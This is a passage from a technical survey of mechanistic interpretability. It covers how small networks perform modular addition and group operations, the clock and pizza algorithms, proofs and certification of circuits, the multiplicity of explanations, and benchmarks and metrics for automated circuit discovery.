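| ½cos(2wx + 2φ) | ¼cos(w(2x − z)) |
| ½cos(2wy + 2φ) | ¼cos(w(2y − z)) |
| cos(w(x + y) + 2φ) | ½cos(w(x + y − z)) |
| cos(w(x − y)) | 0 |

So on average a neuron contributes

    ½cos(w(x + y − z)) + ¼cos(w(2x − z)) + ¼cos(w(2y − z))

The first term is largest at the correct answer, but the others are largest at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the sum of these terms over all 11 frequencies is 5.25 for the correct answer, 11, compared with 2.375 for 6 and 16 (twice 3 and twice 8) and −0.5 for every other answer.

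He and colleagues prove the same result in general. Apart from an overall scale, the logit for z is −1, plus p/2 if z is the correct answer, plus p/4 if z is 2x, plus another p/4 if z is 2y. They call this a flawed indicator function, since a perfect one would be 1 at the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. The false peaks at 2x and 2y need not cause errors, because larger weights widen the gap between them and the correct answer until the correct answer gets nearly all the probability. Gromov's weights avoid the false peaks by using separate phases for the two inputs. The terms for 2x and 2y then keep a phase of φ₁ − φ₂ or its opposite, so they also average to zero.

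Varied frequencies and varied phases both lower the loss. In networks of 128 neurons with weights set by formula, He et al. got a loss of 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11. When they used every frequency but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from a uniform guess.

To test whether a calculation for squaring neurons applies to a network trained with ReLU, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the square, the fourth power and the absolute value, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with the cube or with no function. This is because ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|. The contributions from x cancel between neurons with different phases, leaving those from |x|, which, like x², is the same for x and −x.

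### Competition between frequencies

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. He and colleagues explain how one of them takes over, again for squaring neurons and for very small starting weights. At first the network gives all answers nearly the same probability, and each frequency in each neuron grows almost independently of the rest. Let α be a frequency's strength in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Then, approximately,

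    rate of change of α = 2p × α × β × cos D
    rate of change of β = p × α² × cos D

Meanwhile D moves towards zero, so cos D moves towards 1. A frequency therefore has an advantage if it starts out strong or with its phases nearly aligned.

The advantage grows quickly because the growth rates depend on products of strengths. Suppose two frequencies are fully aligned and each grows at a rate proportional to the square of its strength. If one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1, the first reaches 110 by the time the second reaches 10. He and colleagues compare the starting values to lottery tickets. They prove that if all the frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate.

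While the weights are small, reducing the ordinary loss is nearly the same as increasing the average gap between correct and wrong logits. This connects the competition to the theorem about margins, whose proof uses a similar average.

He et al. begin by writing the weights as waves, whereas *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data. If the first number is always 3, the answer is the second number shifted by 3. Shifting a wave by any amount changes its phase but not its frequency, and the Fourier basis is the set of patterns with this property. Early in training, the main updates to the weights depend on the data through these shifts, so each frequency evolves separately. Weight decay then shrinks neurons towards zero unless at least one of their frequencies grows fast enough. The method also correctly predicted which frequencies would appear in networks trained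 on a different operation, exclusive or.

These results describe early training, and the details differ for ReLU networks. He and colleagues found that a ReLU neuron that starts with a single frequency picks up small amounts of its multiples, such as three and five times that frequency. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights of ReLU networks look more like square waves than cosines. The two findings are compatible, since a square wave consists of one frequency and its odd multiples. In networks with weights set by formula, square waves gave higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU but lower accuracy with squaring. A proof for squaring neurons may therefore correctly predict the frequencies in a ReLU network but not the exact shape of its weights.

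### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues analysed ReLU directly in a transformer that adds modulo 59. The transformer's attention heads always give the two numbers equal weight, so its 512 neurons do the multiplying. Earlier work had described the inputs and outputs of these neurons, but had checked the step between them by trying every input.

As in the network that He and colleagues trained, each neuron's output phase was about twice its input phase. Yip and colleagues noticed that adding up such neurons resembles a standard way to estimate the area under a curve, which is to cover it with thin rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands, the size of its weights determines the width, and its activation times its output wave determines the height. With infinitely many neurons, the area would be exactly

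    ∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full turn and k is the frequency as an angle per step. The right-hand side is the score that the angle algorithm requires for answer c. In the real network this score is also multiplied by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so a frequency contributes almost nothing when a and b are on opposite sides of its circle. The network compensates by also using waves with twice each key frequency.

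This account makes it possible to prove a limit on the error without running the network on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs. The curve can only change so much across the width of one rectangle, which limits the error from each neuron. Adding up these limits takes work that grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. Yip and colleagues used this method to prove that the error is smaller than the typical size of the area. The guarantee is loose, but proving even this much while treating the neurons as a black box would require trying the inputs. They found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

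### Compact proofs

That proof uses the method of *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a small network on every possible input proves how accurate it is. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading any mechanistic explanation this way, because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

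Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for three proofs, each using more of this explanation than the last.

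| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's paths separately and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of every path | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs work like an ablation with the worst possible replacement values. Wherever the explanation doesn't specify what the network does, the proof assumes whatever would harm accuracy most. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee weak but not false. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger in networks whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, which suggests that a guarantee's strength measures how well the explanation fits.

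The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. Suppose a network has 100 leftover terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. The total error will usually be about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for the terms' signs has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the tables of weights that determine attention, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, a strict proof may remain out of reach even for a network that people understand well. They suggest settling for estimates of the typical case. The problem would probably be worse in large models, where errors pass through many layers.

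### Guarantees for circuits

Two papers from 2026 prove properties of circuits found by automatic search, without first explaining what the circuits compute. A circuit that matches the full network on the images a researcher tested may not match it on slightly different ones. To address this, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then calculates a limit on how far the two outputs can differ for any image within a small distance of the given ones. Testing could not establish this limit because there are infinitely many such images.

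The search starts from the whole network and removes a component only if the program can still certify the result, so every circuit it finds is certified. By contrast, across four image tasks, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by testing sample images stayed close enough to the full network throughout the neighbourhood. The certified circuits were only slightly larger (19 components instead of 16 on one task), but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, instead of less than a second.

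Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against a range of replacement values for the components outside it, which partly answers the objection that results depend on the kind of ablation. They show that a circuit may be larger than necessary even if every component seems essential. In a simplified version of their example, a network adds the outputs of three components, each 0 or 1, modulo 2. The first component outputs x₂ and the other two output x₁, so the two copies of x₁ cancel and the total is always x₂. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that still works.

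In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a circuit search would still choose the same components if the collection of examples changed slightly. For image classes such as "digital watch", they repeat the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving out each example with a probability of 60%. They keep a component if they can be confident that the search would select it on more than 95% of such subsets. With 99.9% confidence, each of these decisions would stay the same if any one example were added, removed or replaced. Larger collections allow guarantees against more changes, up to 59 in one case.

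On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the certified circuits kept 34% of the components and classified 95% of images correctly. Ordinary circuits kept 70% and got 83% right, and the full network got 78%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "digital watch" would have scored 100% on watches. A circuit that scores higher than the full network also behaves differently from it, so the higher score is not evidence of faithfulness.

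The method of Anani and colleagues works on GPT-2 Small as well as on image networks. Hadad and colleagues use exact verification, which has so far limited them to small image networks. Neither method guarantees anything about what a component represents. In the watch circuit, the certified neurons mostly respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons that failed certification respond to hands and wrists. These descriptions are based on what activates each neuron and are still hypotheses.

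## Repeating the analysis on other networks and tasks

If the universality claim of Olah and colleagues is right, networks trained on the same task should learn similar circuits. Modular addition is a good test because several teams have used much the same tools to reverse engineer networks that perform it. The teams agree that many of these networks place numbers on circles, but they have disagreed about how the networks combine those numbers.

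### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention heads. The other had fixed, uniform attention, which could only add the two numbers' embeddings together. Both kinds added correctly, but only the one with ordinary attention seemed to add angles as Nanda and colleagues had described. Zhong and colleagues call that algorithm the clock, and they call the uniform-attention model's algorithm the pizza.

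The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle:

    average = cos(wₖ(a − b)/2) × (cos(wₖ(a + b)/2), sin(wₖ(a + b)/2))

The vector in the outer brackets points at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front of it determines how far the average is from the centre, and on which side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their averages on one line through the centre, and the network has to determine which line. The area around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

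Neurons can turn the half angle into the full angle with absolute values, which are easy to compute because one neuron can handle positive totals and another negative ones. For the cosine, for example:

    ½|cos(wₖa) + cos(wₖb)| − ½|sin(wₖa) + sin(wₖb)|
      ≈ |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a + b))

This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. Trained networks use more neurons and a more complicated formula, but they don't have to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. The two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

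    clock: cos(wₖ(a + b − c))
    pizza: |cos(wₖ(a − b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. The two points in each pair average to the centre, so nothing later in the network can distinguish the pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10.

No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some come close. The pizza network mainly used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. At frequency 17, the numbers 30 and 4 are 29/59 of a turn apart, so that circle contributes almost nothing to the answer, 34, and the network must rely on the other two frequencies. If all three have equal weight, the pizza scores for 34 and for one of the two best wrong answers, 54, are as follows.

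| Frequency | Extra factor | Score for 34 | Score for 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.527 |
| 44 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.292 |
| Total | | 0.896 | 0.822 |

The correct answer still wins, but only by 0.07. With the clock's scores it would win by 3 to 1.94.

The pizza network also had three helper circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one. Doubling the frequency turns half a turn into a full turn, so numbers that were opposite now land in the same place. A helper circle contributes

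    −cos(wₖ(a − b)) cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

which gives the correct answer its full score exactly where the main circle fails. With only the three main circles the network got 91.4% of pairs right, and with all six it got 100%. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get everything right.

Helper circles might explain why the embedding of the network that adds modulo 113 contains a sixth frequency, 31, which hardly affects the network's answers. Twice the key frequency 41 is 82, which is equivalent to frequency 31 because the two add up to 113. Zhong and colleagues suspect that helper circles form early in training and that weight decay later makes them unimportant, leaving traces in the embedding. But five of the 51 non-key frequencies are twice a key frequency, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

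### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues isolated each main circle in the pizza network and compared the resulting logits with both the pizza and clock formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would explain about 80%, because the two differ by only one factor, so someone who had tried only the clock formula might well have accepted it.

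Another test, distance irrelevance, measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies across all pairs. The score is near 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm, and near 1 if the difference doesn't matter. The network with uniform attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. The researchers also compared the effects of small changes to each number's embedding. These should be the same in the pizza algorithm, which only uses the average of the two embeddings. Their similarity was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

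The researchers then trained networks with many mixtures of uniform and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at a higher share, perhaps because they have more neurons for the computation. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with some circles working like a clock and others like a pizza.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks, because only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings close enough to circles to be included. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

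### Attempts to reunite them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder fits 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second fits 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one that fits both.

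The circles provide approximate clues for a prime such as 113, which has no smaller factors to provide exact ones. At frequency 14, the closest numbers to 7 are 104, 112, 15 and 23, so neurons with that frequency respond similarly to all five. At frequency 35, the closest numbers to 7 are 36, 78, 49 and 91. Only 7 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets.

Each new frequency rules out more wrong answers, so the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound on this number. For modulus 113, it gives four randomly chosen frequencies at least a 50% chance of making the correct answer outscore every wrong one by more than 10% of the full score. For a modulus 100 times as large, eight are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

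Experiments by McCracken and colleagues also help to reconcile two earlier results. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues requires every frequency, but the network that adds modulo 113 uses five. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding used every frequency, and adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduced this to a handful, for reasons the researchers don't know.

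The abstract algorithm fits almost any network whose neurons compute waves with suitable phases, so it predicts little about how a particular network combines a and b. Two networks that both fit it may therefore combine a and b in different ways.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a more specific claim, which concerns the totals that neurons receive before they replace negative values with zero. If a network keeps a and b separate, each pair of numbers is a pair of points on two circles, and all the pairs together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two points flattens the torus into a disc, which is what the pizza algorithm uses. So the disc is a projection of the torus:

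    torus: (cos wₖa, sin wₖa, cos wₖb, sin wₖb)
    disc:  (cos wₖa + cos wₖb, sin wₖa + sin wₖb)

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found discs in those with uniform attention and those with ordinary attention. They even found a disc in a clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side had a torus. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

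That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the network that adds modulo 113. Its attention heads do the multiplication for two of the five key frequencies, as the clock algorithm requires, and its neurons do it for the other three. The network looks more like one of the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues described.

The networks with circular embeddings all use the same overall strategy. They encode numbers at several frequencies and output the answer that fits all of those frequencies. They differ in which frequencies they use, whether attention or the neurons do the multiplying, and how much their confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers. Studying any of these networks could therefore help explain why addition generalises, but finding which pairs a particular network is most likely to get wrong requires studying that network.

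### Two readings of the same permutation networks

A permutation rearranges a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition, but unlike with permutations, the order doesn't matter.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes one algorithm for all groups. A matrix representation assigns each group element a matrix, or square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination. According to the paper, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the comparison gives 2cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is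 a special case.

In a network trained on permutations of five objects, two matrix representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%. Other networks used other representations and learned them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish weak universality, in which networks follow common principles, from strong universality, in which they learn the same circuits. Their results support the weak form and count against the strong one.

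Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorted permutations into cosets. One coset, for example, contains the 24 permutations that move the object in position 1 to position 5. The researchers found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

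Suppose a neuron has to detect whether two permutations together move an object from position 1 to position 5. The first moves the object to some position i, and the second moves whatever is in some position j to position 5, so the object ends up in position 5 only if i and j are the same. The neuron can check this by giving positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting j's value from i's. If i and j are equal, the result is 0. If i is 2 and j is 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, which rules out every combined permutation that moves the object from position 1 to position 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative results. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together their results identify the combined permutation.

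Stander and colleagues tested this in 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the values for one permutation reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs for both permutations left it at 100%. Replacing each neuron's output with the absolute value of its total made the loss several million times smaller. They think the matrix account wouldn't predict this last result. However, He and colleagues found that networks for modular addition also stay perfectly accurate with absolute values, so the result isn't unique to cosets.

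The two teams could read the same logits differently because their accounts predict the same pattern. In the matrix representation that networks learn most often, comparing a product with an answer c gives the number of objects that the product and c both send to the same position, minus one. Counting the cosets that the product and c share gives that number without subtracting one. Only the steps inside the network can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

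In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. For permutations of four objects, the relevant matrices rotate and reflect a tetrahedron, and each one only rearranges its corners. A neuron's weights give the position of one corner along a fixed direction after each rearrangement. The weights therefore come from a matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and are the same for all permutations that send the corner to the same place, as Stander and colleagues observed.

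The new account also explains why, in the earlier data for five objects, networks learned one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points in a set. The common representation needs a set of five points, so its circuit takes at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points and at least 100 neurons.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then used their explanation to prove lower limits on accuracy, with the method of Gross and colleagues. The proofs took about a third as long as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. A proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any of them. That doesn't refute the coset account, since a different proof might have used it better. But many of the networks without a good guarantee visibly departed from the new account, so the new account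 settles the dispute for only about half of the 100. The team also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and got similar results. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, though different results could have counted against it.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks for every group. They studied only modular addition themselves and relied on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines a less familiar group with 21 elements. For this group, each of the 20 most important neurons concentrated on a single matrix representation.

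### Multiplication, pictures and other learning rules

Nguyen showed that a transformer can multiply modulo 113 by adding exponents, or discrete logarithms. In follow-up experiments, the same structure appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. For 113, it appeared with about 80% of the random starting weights, though the frequencies varied. One of the original network's four frequencies, 56, alternates between 1 and −1 as the exponent increases, so it records whether the exponent is even or odd, which is the kind of exact information the Chinese remainder theorem uses. Nguyen's evidence comes from reading weights and activations, and does not settle whether some networks use another method.

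The angle method also appears in a network that produces pictures instead of logits. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* represents the numbers modulo 23 with the letters A to W. The network receives pictures of two letters and turns random noise into a picture of the answer. With one fixed picture per letter, attention carried waves of four frequencies, and the next layer contained the products that the trigonometric identities require. With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the network seemed to do the arithmetic early and refine the picture later. It could correct a wrong letter that the researchers inserted at an early stage, but not one inserted after a certain point.

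*Grokking Can Be Steered* changes the training procedure instead of the task. Every procedure that led to grokking produced the angle algorithm, and none produced the pizza algorithm. This fits the finding that networks given the two numbers side by side, as these were, form a torus rather than a disc. But the circuits varied in size. With a standard procedure, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When the researchers rescaled the training signal to be equally strong for every neuron, the computation spread over the equivalent of about 254. Networks with larger circuits were more robust to having neurons deleted. Those with smaller circuits later learned subtraction about twice as fast, mostly by using their spare neurons. An analyst therefore can't infer from the algorithm alone how much damage a network will tolerate.

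### Many explanations that pass the same tests

The disagreements so far have been between teams or between networks, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network has a single correct explanation. They used networks small enough to check a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

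They removed components in every possible combination and found 85 different circuits that still gave the right answer on every input. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". On average, a circuit had 536 consistent descriptions, which makes about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network with the swaps used in causal abstraction. Exclusive or has many possible algorithms, for example:

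    (x or y) and not (x and y)
    (x and not y) or (y and not x)

The researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly. Between them they matched the network in 159 different ways.

No network had exactly one circuit description. The median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had fewer spare components.

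Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network in which, as in the earlier ablation example, either component A or component B is enough to do the same job. This network has two smallest circuits, one with only A and one with only B. Researchers can rule out both by intervening on one component at a time. If they switch A off, the whole network still works because of B, but the circuit with only A fails. The circuit with only B fails when they switch B off, so only the circuit with both components passes. Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted might also fail a stricter test, although their swaps were already fairly strict.

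Several papers look for the same problem in language models, where nobody can check every candidate circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of small groups of neurons in trained models. It reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

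Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so nobody has to choose between them. The reply works well when the competing explanations are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such a case in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, where the circuits researchers found with different inputs contained different components but did the same job.

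*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite. It varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Two analysts could therefore both follow accepted practice and give a regulator different accounts of the same model. The clock and pizza algorithms are not interchangeable either. They give the same answer to every sum, but they differ in which sums the network's confidence is lowest on, and Zhong and colleagues used that difference to tell them apart.

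## Testing the methods where the answer is already known

Two different accounts of the same network can both pass the usual tests, leaving researchers with no known answer to check them against. Researchers therefore also try their methods on networks whose mechanism they know in advance. They build a network that follows a particular algorithm, apply a method that has no access to that algorithm, and compare the result with the algorithm.

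### Programs compiled into networks

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs use a language called RASP, which has two main kinds of instruction. One kind computes something at each position separately, and the compiler turns it into an MLP layer. The other kind gathers information from several positions and becomes an attention head. For example, this program calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

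    is_x = 1 if the symbol is "x", otherwise 0
    frac_prevs = average of is_x over the positions so far

On the input "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the program's two variables, one each. One MLP layer computes is_x and one attention head averages it, so a good method should identify only those two components.

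Most weights and activations in a compiled network are exactly zero, unlike those in a trained network, so a method could do well just by picking out the nonzero ones. Lindner and colleagues consider success on compiled networks a minimum requirement. They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compressed residual stream, and found that 6 numbers were enough for the program above. A compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its source code no longer described exactly how. The program marks each symbol's destination by switching on one of several numbers, whereas the compressed network seems to use a single number that varies with the destination.

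### Circuits planted by training

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train networks to contain a chosen circuit. They match each variable in a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, they make the swaps used in causal abstraction and penalise the transformer if its output differs from the program's.

An earlier version of this training had a loophole. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of three components:

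    A = 3x + 2
    B = x
    C = −x

Only A is matched to the program. B and C cancel each other out, so every swap of A gives the predicted result. But ablating B alone would change the output, so B matters even though the answer key leaves it out. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by also swapping the activations of unmatched components and penalising any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data.

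The weights of these networks look much more like those of ordinary trained networks, and the collection now has 86 networks. However, each network does only one small task, so it has too few features to show superposition. Nearly all of the planted algorithms began as short, readable programs, 26 of them written by GPT-4. So the benchmark can show whether a method finds an algorithm that a programmer would write, but not whether it would find one as unexpected as adding angles.

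### Automated circuit discovery

Researchers have mainly used these networks to grade programs that search for circuits automatically. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, describes the usual procedure in three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it, and decide how to measure it.
2. Draw the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge carries the output of one to the input of another. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP layers but about 32,000 edges, because every component can read from all the earlier ones.
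3. Remove edges until only a small graph that preserves the behaviour remains.

Removing an edge means patching it. Each prompt has a corrupted version with a different answer. In the task with names such as Anna and Paul, the corrupted version changes one of them. The network runs on the original prompt, but every removed edge carries its activation from the corrupted one. Khadka scores the result as

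    faithfulness = 1 − (divergence of the circuit) / (divergence with every edge removed)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities for the next word are from the whole network's. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the network perfectly, and 0 means it matches no better than if everything were removed.

ACDC, a method from 2023, patches edges one after another and discards those with little effect on the output. This is slow because the network has to run again for each edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how a small change in each activation would affect the output. The estimate for each edge is

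    estimated effect = (slope of the output) × (change in the activation)

EAP's estimate goes wrong when the slope isn't constant. Suppose the output equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything higher. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching it lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. If the activation moves steadily from 0 to 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the activation's change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

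Activations don't always move steadily, so *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) multiplies the slope at each point by how far the activation moves in that step.

### Results on planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues found that EAP did poorly on their benchmark, while EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested these methods and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep through training, on ten of the networks. They ran each method 30 times per network and made every circuit the same size as the planted one. The table shows how often a circuit alone gave the same answer as the whole network on new inputs.

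| Circuit | Average over ten networks | Worst network |
|---|---|---|
| Planted circuit | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Edge-SP | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| EAP | 86.7% | 25.8% |

EAP-IG also has the best average on MIB, a 2025 benchmark, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. But in nine of the ten networks, the average EAP-IG circuit matched the network's answers more often than the planted circuit did. A high match rate therefore doesn't prove that a method has recovered the true mechanism.

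Scores also depend on how strictly the evaluator removes edges. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the method selected.

All four methods in the table start afresh for each behaviour. Khadka trained a single program to remove edges for twelve behaviours of GPT-2 Small, then applied it unchanged to seven others. Earlier research had identified 44 important components across six of these, and the program's circuits included 42 of them. However, each circuit had between 480 and 1,175 edges in a network with only 156 heads and layers, so circuits of that size would probably include many of the important components anyway. Searching separately for each behaviour gave smaller circuits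 and took less computation.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A better search only helps if better circuits get better scores. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They made some by swapping parts of a known circuit for parts outside it, and took others from the four discovery methods. They used the ten planted circuits and four that researchers had worked out by hand in trained language models.

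Every circuit got two scores. One was faithfulness, based on the KL divergence. The other was agreement, the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the network (or, in one task, a valid answer). A pair was misranked if the circuit with lower agreement had higher faithfulness. These are the rates for pairs found by the same discovery method:

| What replaces the removed activations | Language-model tasks | Planted circuits |
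|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

On the language-model tasks, faithfulness with zeros was only slightly better than choosing at random, which would misrank about half of the pairs. With activations from another prompt, the misranking rate on those tasks ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP to 24.4% for EAP-IG, and the wrong choice lowered agreement by an average of one or two percentage points.

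Some errors were much larger. In one planted network, zero ablation gave the wrong ranking in 72% of the comparisons between the planted circuit and an edited version of it. On average, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

Geng and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the replaced activations, which change what the remaining components receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the normal activations on some of the removed edges, leaving the circuits unchanged. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking and worked on new prompts. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so some successes may be due to chance. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the places where removed edges enter a component was enough.

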